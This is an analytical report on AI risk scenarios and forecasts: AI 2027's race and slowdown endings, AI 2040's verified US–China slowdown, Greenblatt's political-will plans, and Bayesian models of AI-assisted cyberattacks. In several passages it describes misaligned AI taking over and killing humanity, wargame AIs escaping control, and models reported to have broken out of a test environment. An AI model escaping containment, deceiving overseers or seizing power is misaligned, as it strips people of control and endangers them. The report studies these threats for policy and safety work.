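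| Result | The joint AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, and drones kill the survivors | AI brings prosperity, China's government falls, and a world government forms under US control |

The December 2027 negotiations in the slowdown ending show how much AI 2027 leaves out. OpenBrain has replaced Agent-4 with a safer model that speeds up research 20-fold rather than 70-fold, and has lost its lead as a result. But it now has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, so China expects to fall behind for good, wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war. The diplomats have five options: do nothing, go to war, pause AI development, merge the two countries' research, or create an international regulator. Engineers on both sides are already working on ways to check compliance. But neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither is convinced that the checks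 would catch cheating, so they do nothing.

Two months later, OpenBrain's latest model gives the President three strategies: hold back, race or make a deal. The President chooses to race. If Kokotajlo and colleagues had followed every option at both points, the slowdown ending alone could have had as many as 15 versions.

The race ending includes a second chance to change course after the committee's vote. In November 2027 China's leader, frightened by the case for misalignment, offers the pause treaty. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" The President agrees and refuses the treaty. According to the narrative, December was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control, so the treaty might still have helped.

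The hopeful slowdown ending of AI 2027 could still become a lasting dictatorship. An appendix describes how the committee might eventually return its power to democratic institutions or keep it permanently, and presents both outcomes as plausible. Some members may prefer to share power or may expose a colleague's plot to Congress, while others may be ambitious or afraid of what investigators would find out about them.

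### A story built from best guesses

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, repeatedly asking what would happen next. Many times, they reached an ending, scrapped the draft and started again. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first, then the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. In 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that each step in the scenario had been the team's best guess at what was most likely to happen next.

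A series of best guesses can add up to an unlikely story. Lifland explained the problem in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with host Daniel Filan. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance each month, the best guess every month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 52%. The AI 2027 team tried to allow for this, but Lifland thinks they probably should have included more surprises.

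The same problem affects choices by governments. Suppose the United States and China have four separate opportunities to agree on a slowdown, with a 20% chance of agreeing each time. A story that follows the most likely outcome each time would contain no agreement, even though the chance of at least one is 59%. AI 2027 has several moments like this, and in both endings the two governments fail to slow down each time. The only deals they reach are ones their AI systems design.

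The team also explored these choices through about 25 wargames, which informed the scenario along with comments from more than 100 people. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour exercise in which 8 to 14 players act out the development of advanced AI. Past players include researchers from leading labs, congressional staff and journalists. The game starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just automated coding and China has stolen the model. The designers chose this point because they think it is the last one they can predict with anything close to confidence. After it, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves.

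Most games end with superintelligence, which is sometimes aligned and sometimes not. In some, governments pay too little attention and lose power to the leading company. Every game includes cyberattacks, China invades Taiwan in some, and a few have ended in a third world war. The games help find options that a writer working alone would miss, and the team credits them with forcing it to be more concrete. They are much less useful for estimating how likely each option is, because the project does not report how often each result occurred and a congressional staffer playing a president doesn't face a real president's risks.

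### No probability for either ending

AI 2027 gives neither ending a probability. One appendix says the race ending seemed most plausible to the team. The slowdown ending was their guess at the most likely way for humans to remain in control after the same branch point, not an estimate of how likely that was. In the interview, recorded more than a year after publication, Filan suggested that the team thought the race ending more likely. Lifland did not dispute this but gave no figure, saying only that the authors had different exact probabilities for how well things would go after a slowdown.

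Lifland gave rough probabilities for some other parts of the story. He put the chance of Agent-4 developing the particular goals it has in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. At the time of writing, many of the authors put the chance that a misaligned AI in control of the world would kill everyone at close to 50%. By 2026 Lifland's estimate was below 50%, partly because such an AI would need so few resources to keep people alive. The authors therefore think the vote to race could lead to extinction, but also to outcomes in which people survive without any power. Carlsmith would still count those as catastrophes.

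Because the two endings come without probabilities, readers can easily overestimate how much depends on the vote. Survival looks impossible if the committee continues and certain if it slows down. Suppose instead that humanity has a 10% chance of keeping control in the first case and a 30% chance in the second. Changing two votes would then raise the chance by 20 percentage points, which is a lot, but humanity would probably still lose control after a slowdown.

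In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain builds a superintelligence and some people beg for more time to make sure that it is aligned, but DeepCent is too close behind. The new training methods happen to have worked. Lifland, a co-author, said that the team spent some time trying to write a version in which humanity could survive even if a delay of two or three months was too short to solve alignment, but they could not find realistic political events that would give humanity more time. When Filan asked whether humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in the published ending, Lifland agreed.

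In two appendices, the AI 2027 team warns readers not to treat the slowdown ending as advice. The team thinks slowing down was the better choice in October 2027, but it rejects many of the decisions that follow and considers the story's technical assumptions optimistic. In one appendix, it attributes the good result partly to luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". It also suggests that some leading companies seem to be aiming for roughly this outcome, and invites them to write down what they have in mind. In 2026, the team set out its preferred course in a plan called AI 2040.

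To put a probability on each ending, the team would need to estimate how likely alignment is to succeed under different decisions. Lifland has tried a very simple model in which the chance of success depends on how much computing power a company uses for alignment and how well its leaders make decisions. This would let a user vary the company's effort gradually instead of choosing between racing and slowing down. But Lifland thinks the hard part is knowing how much a given amount of effort changes an AI's goals, and does not yet have a good way to estimate that.

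### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The same group handles the choice differently in its numerical forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

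These forecasts gave much earlier dates than the group's previous ones. In August, Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group changed its forecasts mainly because of a report by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup, which put the real world five months ahead of AI 2027.

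The prediction for the superhuman AI researcher assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Lifland and colleagues do not forecast whether labs or governments will choose a slowdown. They recommend one, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align such a system. Without the assumption, the forecast would amount to a prediction that their own advice will fail.

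To get an overall forecast, a reader has to supply the missing probability of a slowdown. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 70% without a slowdown and 10% with one. If a slowdown has a 20% chance, the overall figure is 58%. If its chance is 50%, the figure falls to 40%. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore disagree about the date because one thinks governments are more likely to bring about a slowdown.

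"Assuming no slowdown" can also mean two things, which differ in the same way as seeing a lab deploy and making it deploy. Imagine that progress is equally likely to be fast, with a 90% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, or slower, with a 30% chance. If nobody could slow it down, the overall chance would be 60%. Now suppose that governments would order a slowdown in 40% of the fast cases, because the results alarm them, and in none of the slower ones. Someone who learns only that no slowdown has been ordered should put the chance at 52.5%, since the lack of an order suggests slower progress. Lifland and colleagues seem to mean the first kind of figure, which describes how the technology would develop if nobody intervened. That figure is more useful to a government deciding whether to act, because it describes what the government would be preventing.

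### Two endings, one leading company, one rival

AI 2027's two detailed endings can make other outcomes seem less likely than they are. Neither ending contains a major war or a pause that both countries keep to, although the wargames sometimes produced wars. The committee's choice also looks simpler than it would be in practice. A real committee could restrict Agent-4 for two weeks while it gathered evidence, or agree to stop if China did.

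The authors think two endings are better than one, and Lifland said they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. They explored many other branches while writing, and they invite readers to continue the story from wherever those readers think it goes wrong. Their website links to an alternative branch by David Abecassis, an early adviser, and offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. These steps are a reasonable reply to a charge of overconfidence, but most people will only see the two main endings.

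Other critics object to the slowdown ending itself. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) website, calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". Its writer accepts that the authors did not intend the slowdown ending to be realistic, and thinks such exercises in hope are valuable if readers recognize them as such. The disagreement with the authors is fairly small, since Lifland also says the ending depends on luck. It matters most to readers who take the slowdown ending as evidence that a delay of a few months would be enough.

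Some online critics point out that China's AI is misaligned in both endings and that only an American AI is ever aligned, so making AI safe and helping America win seem to be the same goal. The race ending partly answers this objection, because America keeps its lead and its own AI helps to kill everyone. China's leader is also more willing to stop in that ending than the American President is. But the criticism seems right about the slowdown ending, where the Chinese government suspects that its model is misaligned, gives in to wishful thinking and picks an alignment method that won't slow it down. Neither ending shows China taking the danger more seriously than the United States and slowing down first.

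America's other AI companies make almost no choices. AI 2027 places them three to nine months behind OpenBrain, and in the slowdown ending their leaders agree to let the government close their projects in return for a share of power. Lifland told AXRP that OpenAI probably had a clear lead when the team started writing in early 2024. The race looked closer by the time they published, but changing the number of leading companies would have meant rewriting the whole scenario. Lifland now thinks that a close race is more likely and that the team could have foreseen it.

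A vote by one company's committee would decide much less if there were several leading companies, because a cautious majority at OpenBrain could not stop a rival with a similar model. Lifland expects the companies would distrust one another as well as China, which would make the race worse. They would probably release models sooner, so the public would know more about what AI could do. Power might be less concentrated because each company could check the others, although a government that favoured one company could still help it crush its competitors. Some companies might also have aligned AI while others did not.

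### Lab staff ask the government for help

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing AI development, in case AI systems began designing their successors faster than people could understand or control them. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

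In AI 2027, an anonymous leak brings the warning to the public, and the company's leaders have to respond to it. In 2026, some lab leaders signed the warning themselves. Experts told Nolan that no single company can credibly slow down alone, and that the labs wanted neutral rules that would bind every company at the same time, with some way to check compliance. OpenBrain's committee could not have provided such rules. It can slow down only one company, and OpenBrain loses its lead within two months when it does. The closest match in AI 2027 is the international pause or regulator that diplomats in the slowdown ending discuss but fail to agree on.

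The appeals became more urgent over the following weeks. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

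Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave much the same answer as the committee's less worried advisers. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In AI 2027, China calls for a pause before the vote and offers a treaty after it, so the American argument for racing rests either on a mistake about China or on a wish to win. These offers are fictional and aren't evidence about the real Chinese government. But Bessent's claim is a prediction about what China will do, and one way to test it is to propose a pause that both sides can verify, which the staff were asking for the tools to do.

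In 2026, after two of its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios. In its disclosure about the break-in, which Nolan quoted, OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. This resembles the shelving of Agent-4, but the decision was easier in two respects. OpenAI knew that the break-in had happened, whereas OpenBrain's committee had to judge ambiguous test results. OpenAI also described the model as a research prototype that it had never planned to release, while OpenBrain depended on Agent-4 for most of its progress.

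The signatures are weaker evidence of how the signers would vote on a committee like OpenBrain's. A company gives up very little by signing a request for future tools, whereas the six members who vote to slow down give up a lead immediately. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote on X that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

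## AI 2040 and estimates that depend on political will

In July 2026 the AI 2027 team published a second long scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, to set out what it thinks governments should do. The United States and China agree to slow AI development and can verify each other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, though "plausible enough to aim for". Even with the slowdown, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work by 2036–37, although Axios' *First look* (2026) reduced the proposal to "slow everything down".

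Once a scenario recommends a choice, the rest of it becomes a conditional forecast. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explained that readers should take events other than the main recommendations as predictions of what would happen if governments followed those recommendations. Some events mix recommendation with prediction. For example, the authors recommend a citizens' dividend with a share for people abroad, but in the scenario the United States pays foreigners less than its own citizens because the authors think it would. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, many readers struggled to tell the aims from the concessions to realism.

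### Five options for a president

AI is the main issue in the scenario's 2028 presidential election. The winner can choose among five plans, each with its own scenario.

| Plan | What the United States does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| D: default | Lets companies race to automate AI research and puts AI in charge of military projects | No deal, and a race with China |
| C: burn the lead | Adds safety rules, but only as many as it can afford without losing its lead of a few months | No deal, and a slightly slower race |
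| B: fight China | Does the same, and also sabotages Chinese AI to gain time | No deal, and a race with open conflict |
| A: coordinated slowdown | Makes a verified deal with China | Superintelligence in 2040, after years of work on alignment |
| S: shut it all down | Stops AI development by international agreement | A long halt with no definite ending |

In Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States won't let China check American compliance. This is more informative than the committee vote in AI 2027 because it shows what would have to change. The shorter scenarios are less informative about how dangerous each plan is. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the authors said that these scenarios trail off ambiguously. Kokotajlo does think that AI systems would more likely than not turn against people under current race conditions.

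A reader of the announcement pointed out that none of the five plans has the government take over the AI companies, even though it has legal powers it might use and the companies are unpopular. The President does something close to this in AI 2027's slowdown ending.

### What the two countries agree to

Plan A relies on fast AI progress needing enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. The two governments control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them to sites that the other side's inspectors can visit. The companies publish how they train their models and what their research data centres are doing, but not their customers' conversations. Each country still regulates its own companies, but it can see what the other allows and can complain, bargain or threaten.

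Development stops for about six months in 2029 while the inspectors set up their equipment, then continues at a cautious pace. It pauses again in the 2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems work on alignment under guard, and the pause can continue if they haven't solved it.

A collapse of the deal would be more dangerous later, because the world would have more chips. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that is a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. The plan therefore lets each country destroy the other's new data centres. One option is to use chips that stop working unless the rival keeps sending a code. Another is for the United States to build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where each could seize the other's sites without attacking the other's home territory.

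### One choice assumed, the other argued for

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed some text to the new scenario, describes its rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. America makes only good choices, and everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when they would benefit. The American government is in effect a decision node that the authors set in advance. China's choice has to follow from its interests, as in a race model, although the authors argue for that choice in prose instead of solving for an equilibrium.

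Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders would probably refuse the deal today, because they don't take loss of control very seriously and believe waiting favors them. They might accept if an accident frightened them, or if they concluded that America's advantage in computing power would keep them behind until superintelligence arrived. In the second case, they would prefer an enforced slowdown to losing, even if they didn't fear the technology.

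Kokotajlo thinks the choice to make a deal is probably harder for the United States, because the leading country is more likely to think that things are going well and carry on. AI 2040 assumes that the United States agrees and argues that the other country would too. This is a reasonable way to advise an American president, but it makes the scenario weak evidence that a deal would happen.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a shared fear doesn't mean two countries can agree on terms. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions most likely to make Washington refuse an agreement. If China would sign only with at least 45% of the two countries' combined computing power, and the United States only with at least 60%, no division would satisfy both, however good the inspections. Friedman also doubts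 that a president could deliver the American side of an agreement alone, since Congress controls the money, the Senate has to approve formal treaties and private companies own the data centres.

Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events. He would now have the United States regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it, partly because an offer is more believable from a country that has already accepted the drawbacks of regulation. Regulating first would also bring some benefit right away, even if the talks took too long. China would catch up somewhat, but Kokotajlo expects this effect to be small because much Chinese progress follows from American progress.

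### Whether cheating would pay

The authors assume that neither country trusts the other, so they work out what a secret project could achieve. In one branch of AI 2040, the Chinese Communist Party builds one beneath a hydroelectric power station. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The project needs chips that the inspectors don't know about. Alexander reports an estimate that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The project in this branch has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100s, when the world has about 200 million.
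2. It needs power, a building and staff, and has to keep all of them secret from foreign intelligence.
3. It has to advance fast enough to overtake the open projects, which have far more computing power. According to Alexander, even the full missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.
4. To win, the project must both stay hidden and advance fast enough. The authors put the chance of this at less than 10%.
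5. They conclude that a covert project would not be worth attempting.

The last step needs more than a probability. Let *p* be the chance that cheating succeeds, *V* the gain from success compared with keeping the deal, and *L* the loss from failure. Cheating pays if

*pV* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

When *p* is 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than nine times the loss. The gain may well be smaller than that, but a government that expects superintelligence to determine who dominates the world could set *V* very high.

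A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing America could be a goal in itself for China. The reader argued that China would then gain by signing the deal and running a secret project, even if the project never worked, so the chance of it trying would be much higher than 10%. This confuses two probabilities, because the authors' 10% figure is the chance that a covert project wins, not the chance that China starts one. China would also slow America by signing and complying, so this benefit is a reason to sign but doesn't by itself favour cheating.

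The objection is stronger when it concerns what China would lose by getting caught. Suppose China values keeping the deal at 10, winning through a secret project at 40 and a return to the race at 0. Suppose also that every failed project is discovered and ends the deal. With a 10% chance of success, cheating is worth 4 on average, so China complies. But if several years of slower American progress have let Chinese companies catch up, a return to the race might be worth 8. Cheating is then worth 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 8 = 11.2, so China cheats even though the project's chance of success is still 10%.

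AI 2040 has a partial answer in its rule about destroying data centres, which is meant to return both countries to their positions before the deal. Kokotajlo adds that the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout. Neither point covers what Chinese companies would have learned from years of published American research. Kokotajlo concedes the general problem in another context, where he says that nobody can really uninvent an algorithm.

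The threat to destroy data centres also has to be believable. Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo about a worry raised by the researcher Tom Davidson, that a country that destroys its rival's computing power would lose its own in return, and with it much of its economy. If that loss would be 30% as bad for the United States as a disaster, it should act only when it thinks the chance of disaster is above 30%. Another country could then go ahead with a project that the United States thought had a 20% chance of causing disaster. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen, and says the plan deliberately makes an attack harmful to the attacker, because otherwise governments might destroy data centres over a trade dispute. He argues that a project which other countries don't consider dangerous enough to stop would still be an improvement on the present race.

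### Algorithms that need fewer chips

Controls on data centres work only while dangerous AI needs data centres. A commenter on the announcement predicted that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted legal limits on sharing AI research, like those on nuclear weapons design, and thought that Plan A's rule of publishing everything would do the opposite.

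The authors replied that Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms and gets most of its growth from additional chips. One of them was open to stricter limits if there were political will for them, but warned that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials shared an efficient algorithm and kept it from everybody else, each government could run it in secret, which would undermine the deal.

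It is uncertain how much Plan A can slow algorithmic progress. Publication should weaken a company's reason to invest in new methods, since rivals can copy them, but first movers still gain something. One commenter said that co-author Romeo Dean had conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators. Another commenter doubted that regulators could slow progress more than twofold. This commenter imagined an Indian company releasing a model that seems subtly cleverer while the American regulator is busy with complaints about bias and harm to fish, and other companies copying the method before anyone acts.

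Kokotajlo replies more generally that if a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny share of the world's chips, the largest companies could get there in a few months, and the present race is even more dangerous than it looks. That is a good reason to want a deal, but it would also make the deal harder to enforce. Alexander accepts that such deals become impossible once university-grade hardware is enough to build superintelligence, and he gives this as one reason to finish the alignment work within a few decades.

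### Slowing down or shutting down

AI 2040 favors Plan A over Plan S mainly because it expects any agreement to break down eventually. Friedman reports its estimate of a 48% chance that the Plan A deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk is constant. At that rate, a shutdown would have about a 20% chance of lasting 25 years and a 4% chance of lasting 50.

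One commenter suggested making a collapse of the agreement less dangerous by destroying the factories that make advanced chips and the machines used to equip them. Rebuilding the industry might take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could revive the agreement. An author answered that this could be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more if everyone else had stopped, whereas under Plan A the open projects could stay ahead of it. The commenter replied that anyone who cheated under Plan A would have more to seize, because the world would be full of data centres and robots. The author didn't think it was obvious which plan was better.

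The two plans may also be stages of one policy. Mowshowitz quotes Soares, who doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. An estimate of the risk under Plan A should include the chance of such a switch. Kokotajlo might prefer Plan S if he became convinced that agreements could last for decades.

### The chance that governments adopt Plan A

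Unlike AI 2027, AI 2040 comes with a probability. According to 80,000 Hours, the authors give Plan A "or something like it" a 5–20% chance. Friedman reports a range of 3–15% for individual authors. The looser wording "or something like it" may explain some of the gap, and Lawfare mentions that Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan. If the chance of adoption is 10% and the 48% estimate of failure is right, the chance of a deal that works for ten years is about 5%.

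The team's roughly 100 wargames suggest that the timing of political will matters as much as its strength. American and Chinese players have quite often agreed to shut AI down, but usually after an AI had escaped or gone rogue, when it was too late. Three or four games ended with an international shutdown, a secret government project and a rogue AI moving between laptops, all at once. The written plan also has a timing problem, because the scenario's deal starts in 2029, later than the team's November forecast for a superhuman AI researcher.

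In about ten further games, the players began with an informal agreement between the US and China to try something like Plan A. These games went much better on average. But in roughly two of them, governments limited computing power without making research transparent, so alignment made little progress, and then a new administration let companies race ahead. The games help identify ways a deal could fail, but ten are far too few to estimate how often it would.

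Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A. AI 2040 identifies the most worrying failure as regulators approving a dangerous system by mistake, especially in the deal's early years. The overall risk also depends on how likely Plan A is to be adopted and how high the risk is without it. If the risk without Plan A is 60% and the chance of adoption is 10%, the overall risk is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 60% = 55.5%. Doubling the chance of adoption lowers it to 51%. Plan A could therefore greatly reduce the risk if adopted and still make little difference to the overall forecast.

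### Greenblatt's levels of political will

This calculation treats adoption as all or nothing. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, had already described a range of cases. Ryan Greenblatt is one of the six authors of AI 2040 listed in the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. His plans run from A to E, in order of how much political will each requires:

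- Plan A needs strong international cooperation, which provides about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled transition.
- Plan B has the US government secure one to three years of lead time.
- Plan C has the leading AI company spend its lead of two to nine months on preventing misalignment.
- Plan D is for a company with very little interest in the problem, where a small team has to use limited computing power as well as it can.
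- Plan E is for even less political will than D.

AI 2040 presents its lettered plans as options for a president, who can choose any of them. Greenblatt's scheme uses similar letters, but each plan is a response to the amount of political will, which is mostly outside the planner's control. A safety researcher in a Plan D company can't choose Plan A. The same level of will is a chance node for the researcher and partly a decision for the government. The AI 2040 team's own technical advice also assumes a particular level of political will. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains that the roadmap is for a responsible company in a Plan C world.

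A modeller can turn such a scheme into an estimate by giving each level of political will a probability and a risk of AI takeover. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not Greenblatt's.

| Political will | Probability | Takeover risk at this level | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: international cooperation | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| B: US government | 15% | 20% | 3.0% |
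| C: leading company | 20% | 30% | 6.0% |
| D: small team | 35% | 50% | 17.5% |
| E: even less | 20% | 70% | 14.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 41.5% |

The total is a forecast, like the result of Carlsmith's multiplication, but readers can also use the rows to calculate how much a change in political will would change the risk. If a campaign moves ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the total falls by 0.1 × (50% − 10%), or four points, to 37.5%. Moving the same ten points from Plan E to Plan D, perhaps by persuading a careless company to hire a small safety team, lowers the total by two points. The same table can be used for technical work. A method that halved the risk in Plan D worlds would lower the total by 8.75 points, as much as moving about 22 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A.

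Partial success also counts, whereas *AI Survival Stories* treats a temporary ban as a failure. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Greenblatt makes a related point about AI 2040, saying that Plan A isn't likely but that worse versions of it would still help and could develop into better ones.

Subtracting one row from another can still mislead, because whatever creates political will may also affect the risk. Suppose international cooperation leaves a 5% risk of takeover if alignment is easy and 25% if it is hard, while a small team alone leaves risks of 30% and 70%. If frightening accidents bring governments together, alignment might be hard in 80% of the worlds where they cooperate and in only 40% of those where a small team works alone. The two rows would then show risks of 21% and 46%, a difference of 25 points. But a campaign that brought cooperation to the small-team worlds would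 cut their risk from 46% to 13%, a reduction of 33 points.

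## Risk models and scenarios written for regulators and governments

Some risk models are meant for readers whose decisions affect the risk, such as a lab considering a release or a minister choosing a policy. These models usually leave the reader's decision open so that readers can compare options. Barrett and Baum represented such decisions as nodes in ASI-PATH. Two recent projects on AI-assisted cyberattacks and a set of British government scenarios leave them outside the model.

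### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much more damage attackers could do with AI's help. It models nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from amateurs sending phishing emails to the most capable state agencies spying. Other scenarios include ransomware attacks on companies and sabotage of infrastructure.

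In each scenario, the expected damage per year is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Suppose 100 groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed and each success causes $200,000 in damage. The annual damage is $20 million. If AI raises each of the four factors by a quarter, the damage rises to about $49 million.

Murray and colleagues estimate the probability that an attack succeeds by splitting the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. Typical steps are getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. The attack succeeds only if every step does, so a Bayesian network multiplies together the probability that each step succeeds given that the one before it did.

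The network starts from the AI's results on two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking-competition puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). For a given task, experts estimate each factor assuming attackers have an AI that can do that task and all easier ones. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for ransomware attacks on small companies, then discussed and revised their answers. Because this process takes weeks or months, Murray and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts for the other scenarios.

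As a check, the simulated experts also assessed the small-company scenario. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase total risk much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much.

The estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and the largest increase was for amateur phishing. The risk was higher still with an AI that could do every benchmark task, which is probably the more relevant case by late 2026. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario. Murray and colleagues chose only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the seven out of nine doesn't represent cyberattacks in general.

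In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the unlikely, very costly outcomes and lowered the average, so the apparent reduction is at least partly a side effect of the method. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

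### Attackers respond to AI, but labs and defenders do not

| Choice | How the nine models treat it |
|---|---|
| Whether to attack, and how often | Experts estimate it for each level of AI capability |
| How well targets defend themselves | Part of the original success rates, with no response to AI |
| Whether a lab releases a capable model | Attackers already have the model |
| How strong the lab's safeguards are | Attackers get past them completely |
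| What governments do | No variable of its own, though some simulated experts considered the risk of detection by police |

Murray and colleagues leave out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. They may be right at first, but leaving out new defences can change the estimate a lot. In the example above, AI raises the success rate from 5% to 6.25%. If defenders used AI to bring it down to 4%, the damage would be about $31 million instead of $49 million.

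The paper assumes that safeguards fail because determined users can get around them. It suggests that a later version could include the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to AI. This probability should apply only to the damage that AI adds, because attackers can still attack without it. In the example, AI adds about $29 million in damage, so safeguards that kept AI from 90% of attackers would cut that to roughly $3 million.

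The models currently produce the same estimate whether a lab's safeguards are excellent or useless. Even the filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 would not change it. The models are therefore more useful for deciding how much protection a capability needs than for judging whether a particular release is acceptable.

### A limit that triggers a decision

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks as a way for labs and regulators to judge when a risk has become intolerable. Many AI companies have published thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities, but most of these thresholds rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". Most also compare a new model with existing AI rather than with a world without AI, so the risk can grow in small steps that each look acceptable. A few are more precise. The AI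 company Magic, for example, sets one of its thresholds at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks.

The proposed network would have nodes for AI capabilities, attackers' behaviour, defences and the circumstances of deployment. Its final node would give the probability of each risk level (low, medium, high or intolerable). Users could change one node at a time to see which defence helps most, or set the final node to "intolerable" and work back to the most likely causes. They could test defences more easily than in the nine cyberattack models because defences have their own nodes.

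The result is meant to prompt a decision outside the network, such as halting development, restricting deployment or spending more on protection. The proposal does not set the level at which this should happen, and it treats the meaning of "intolerable" as a question for society rather than statistics. It also warns that people exposed to cyberattacks have little control over the companies and governments that impose the risk.

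The lab's decision should be kept out of the calculation because including it can make a release that breaks the rules appear acceptable. Suppose a rule forbids a lab to release any model with more than a 10% chance of causing intolerable harm. For its newest model, the chance is 20% if the lab releases it and 1% if it doesn't. A modeller who expects the lab to be cautious gives release a 30% probability, so the overall risk in the network is 6.7%. Because this is below the limit, the lab releases the model, which raises the risk to 20%. To apply the rule properly, the lab has to set the deployment node to "release" and use the 20% figure.

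### Five futures for British officials

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that British officials can use to test their policies. It scores each future from 1 to 5 on six axes.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
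| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and good models are widely available. A high score for security means that AI systems stay under control and people misuse them less. The scores are relative, so even a capability score of 1 means AI well beyond what existed in mid-2026.

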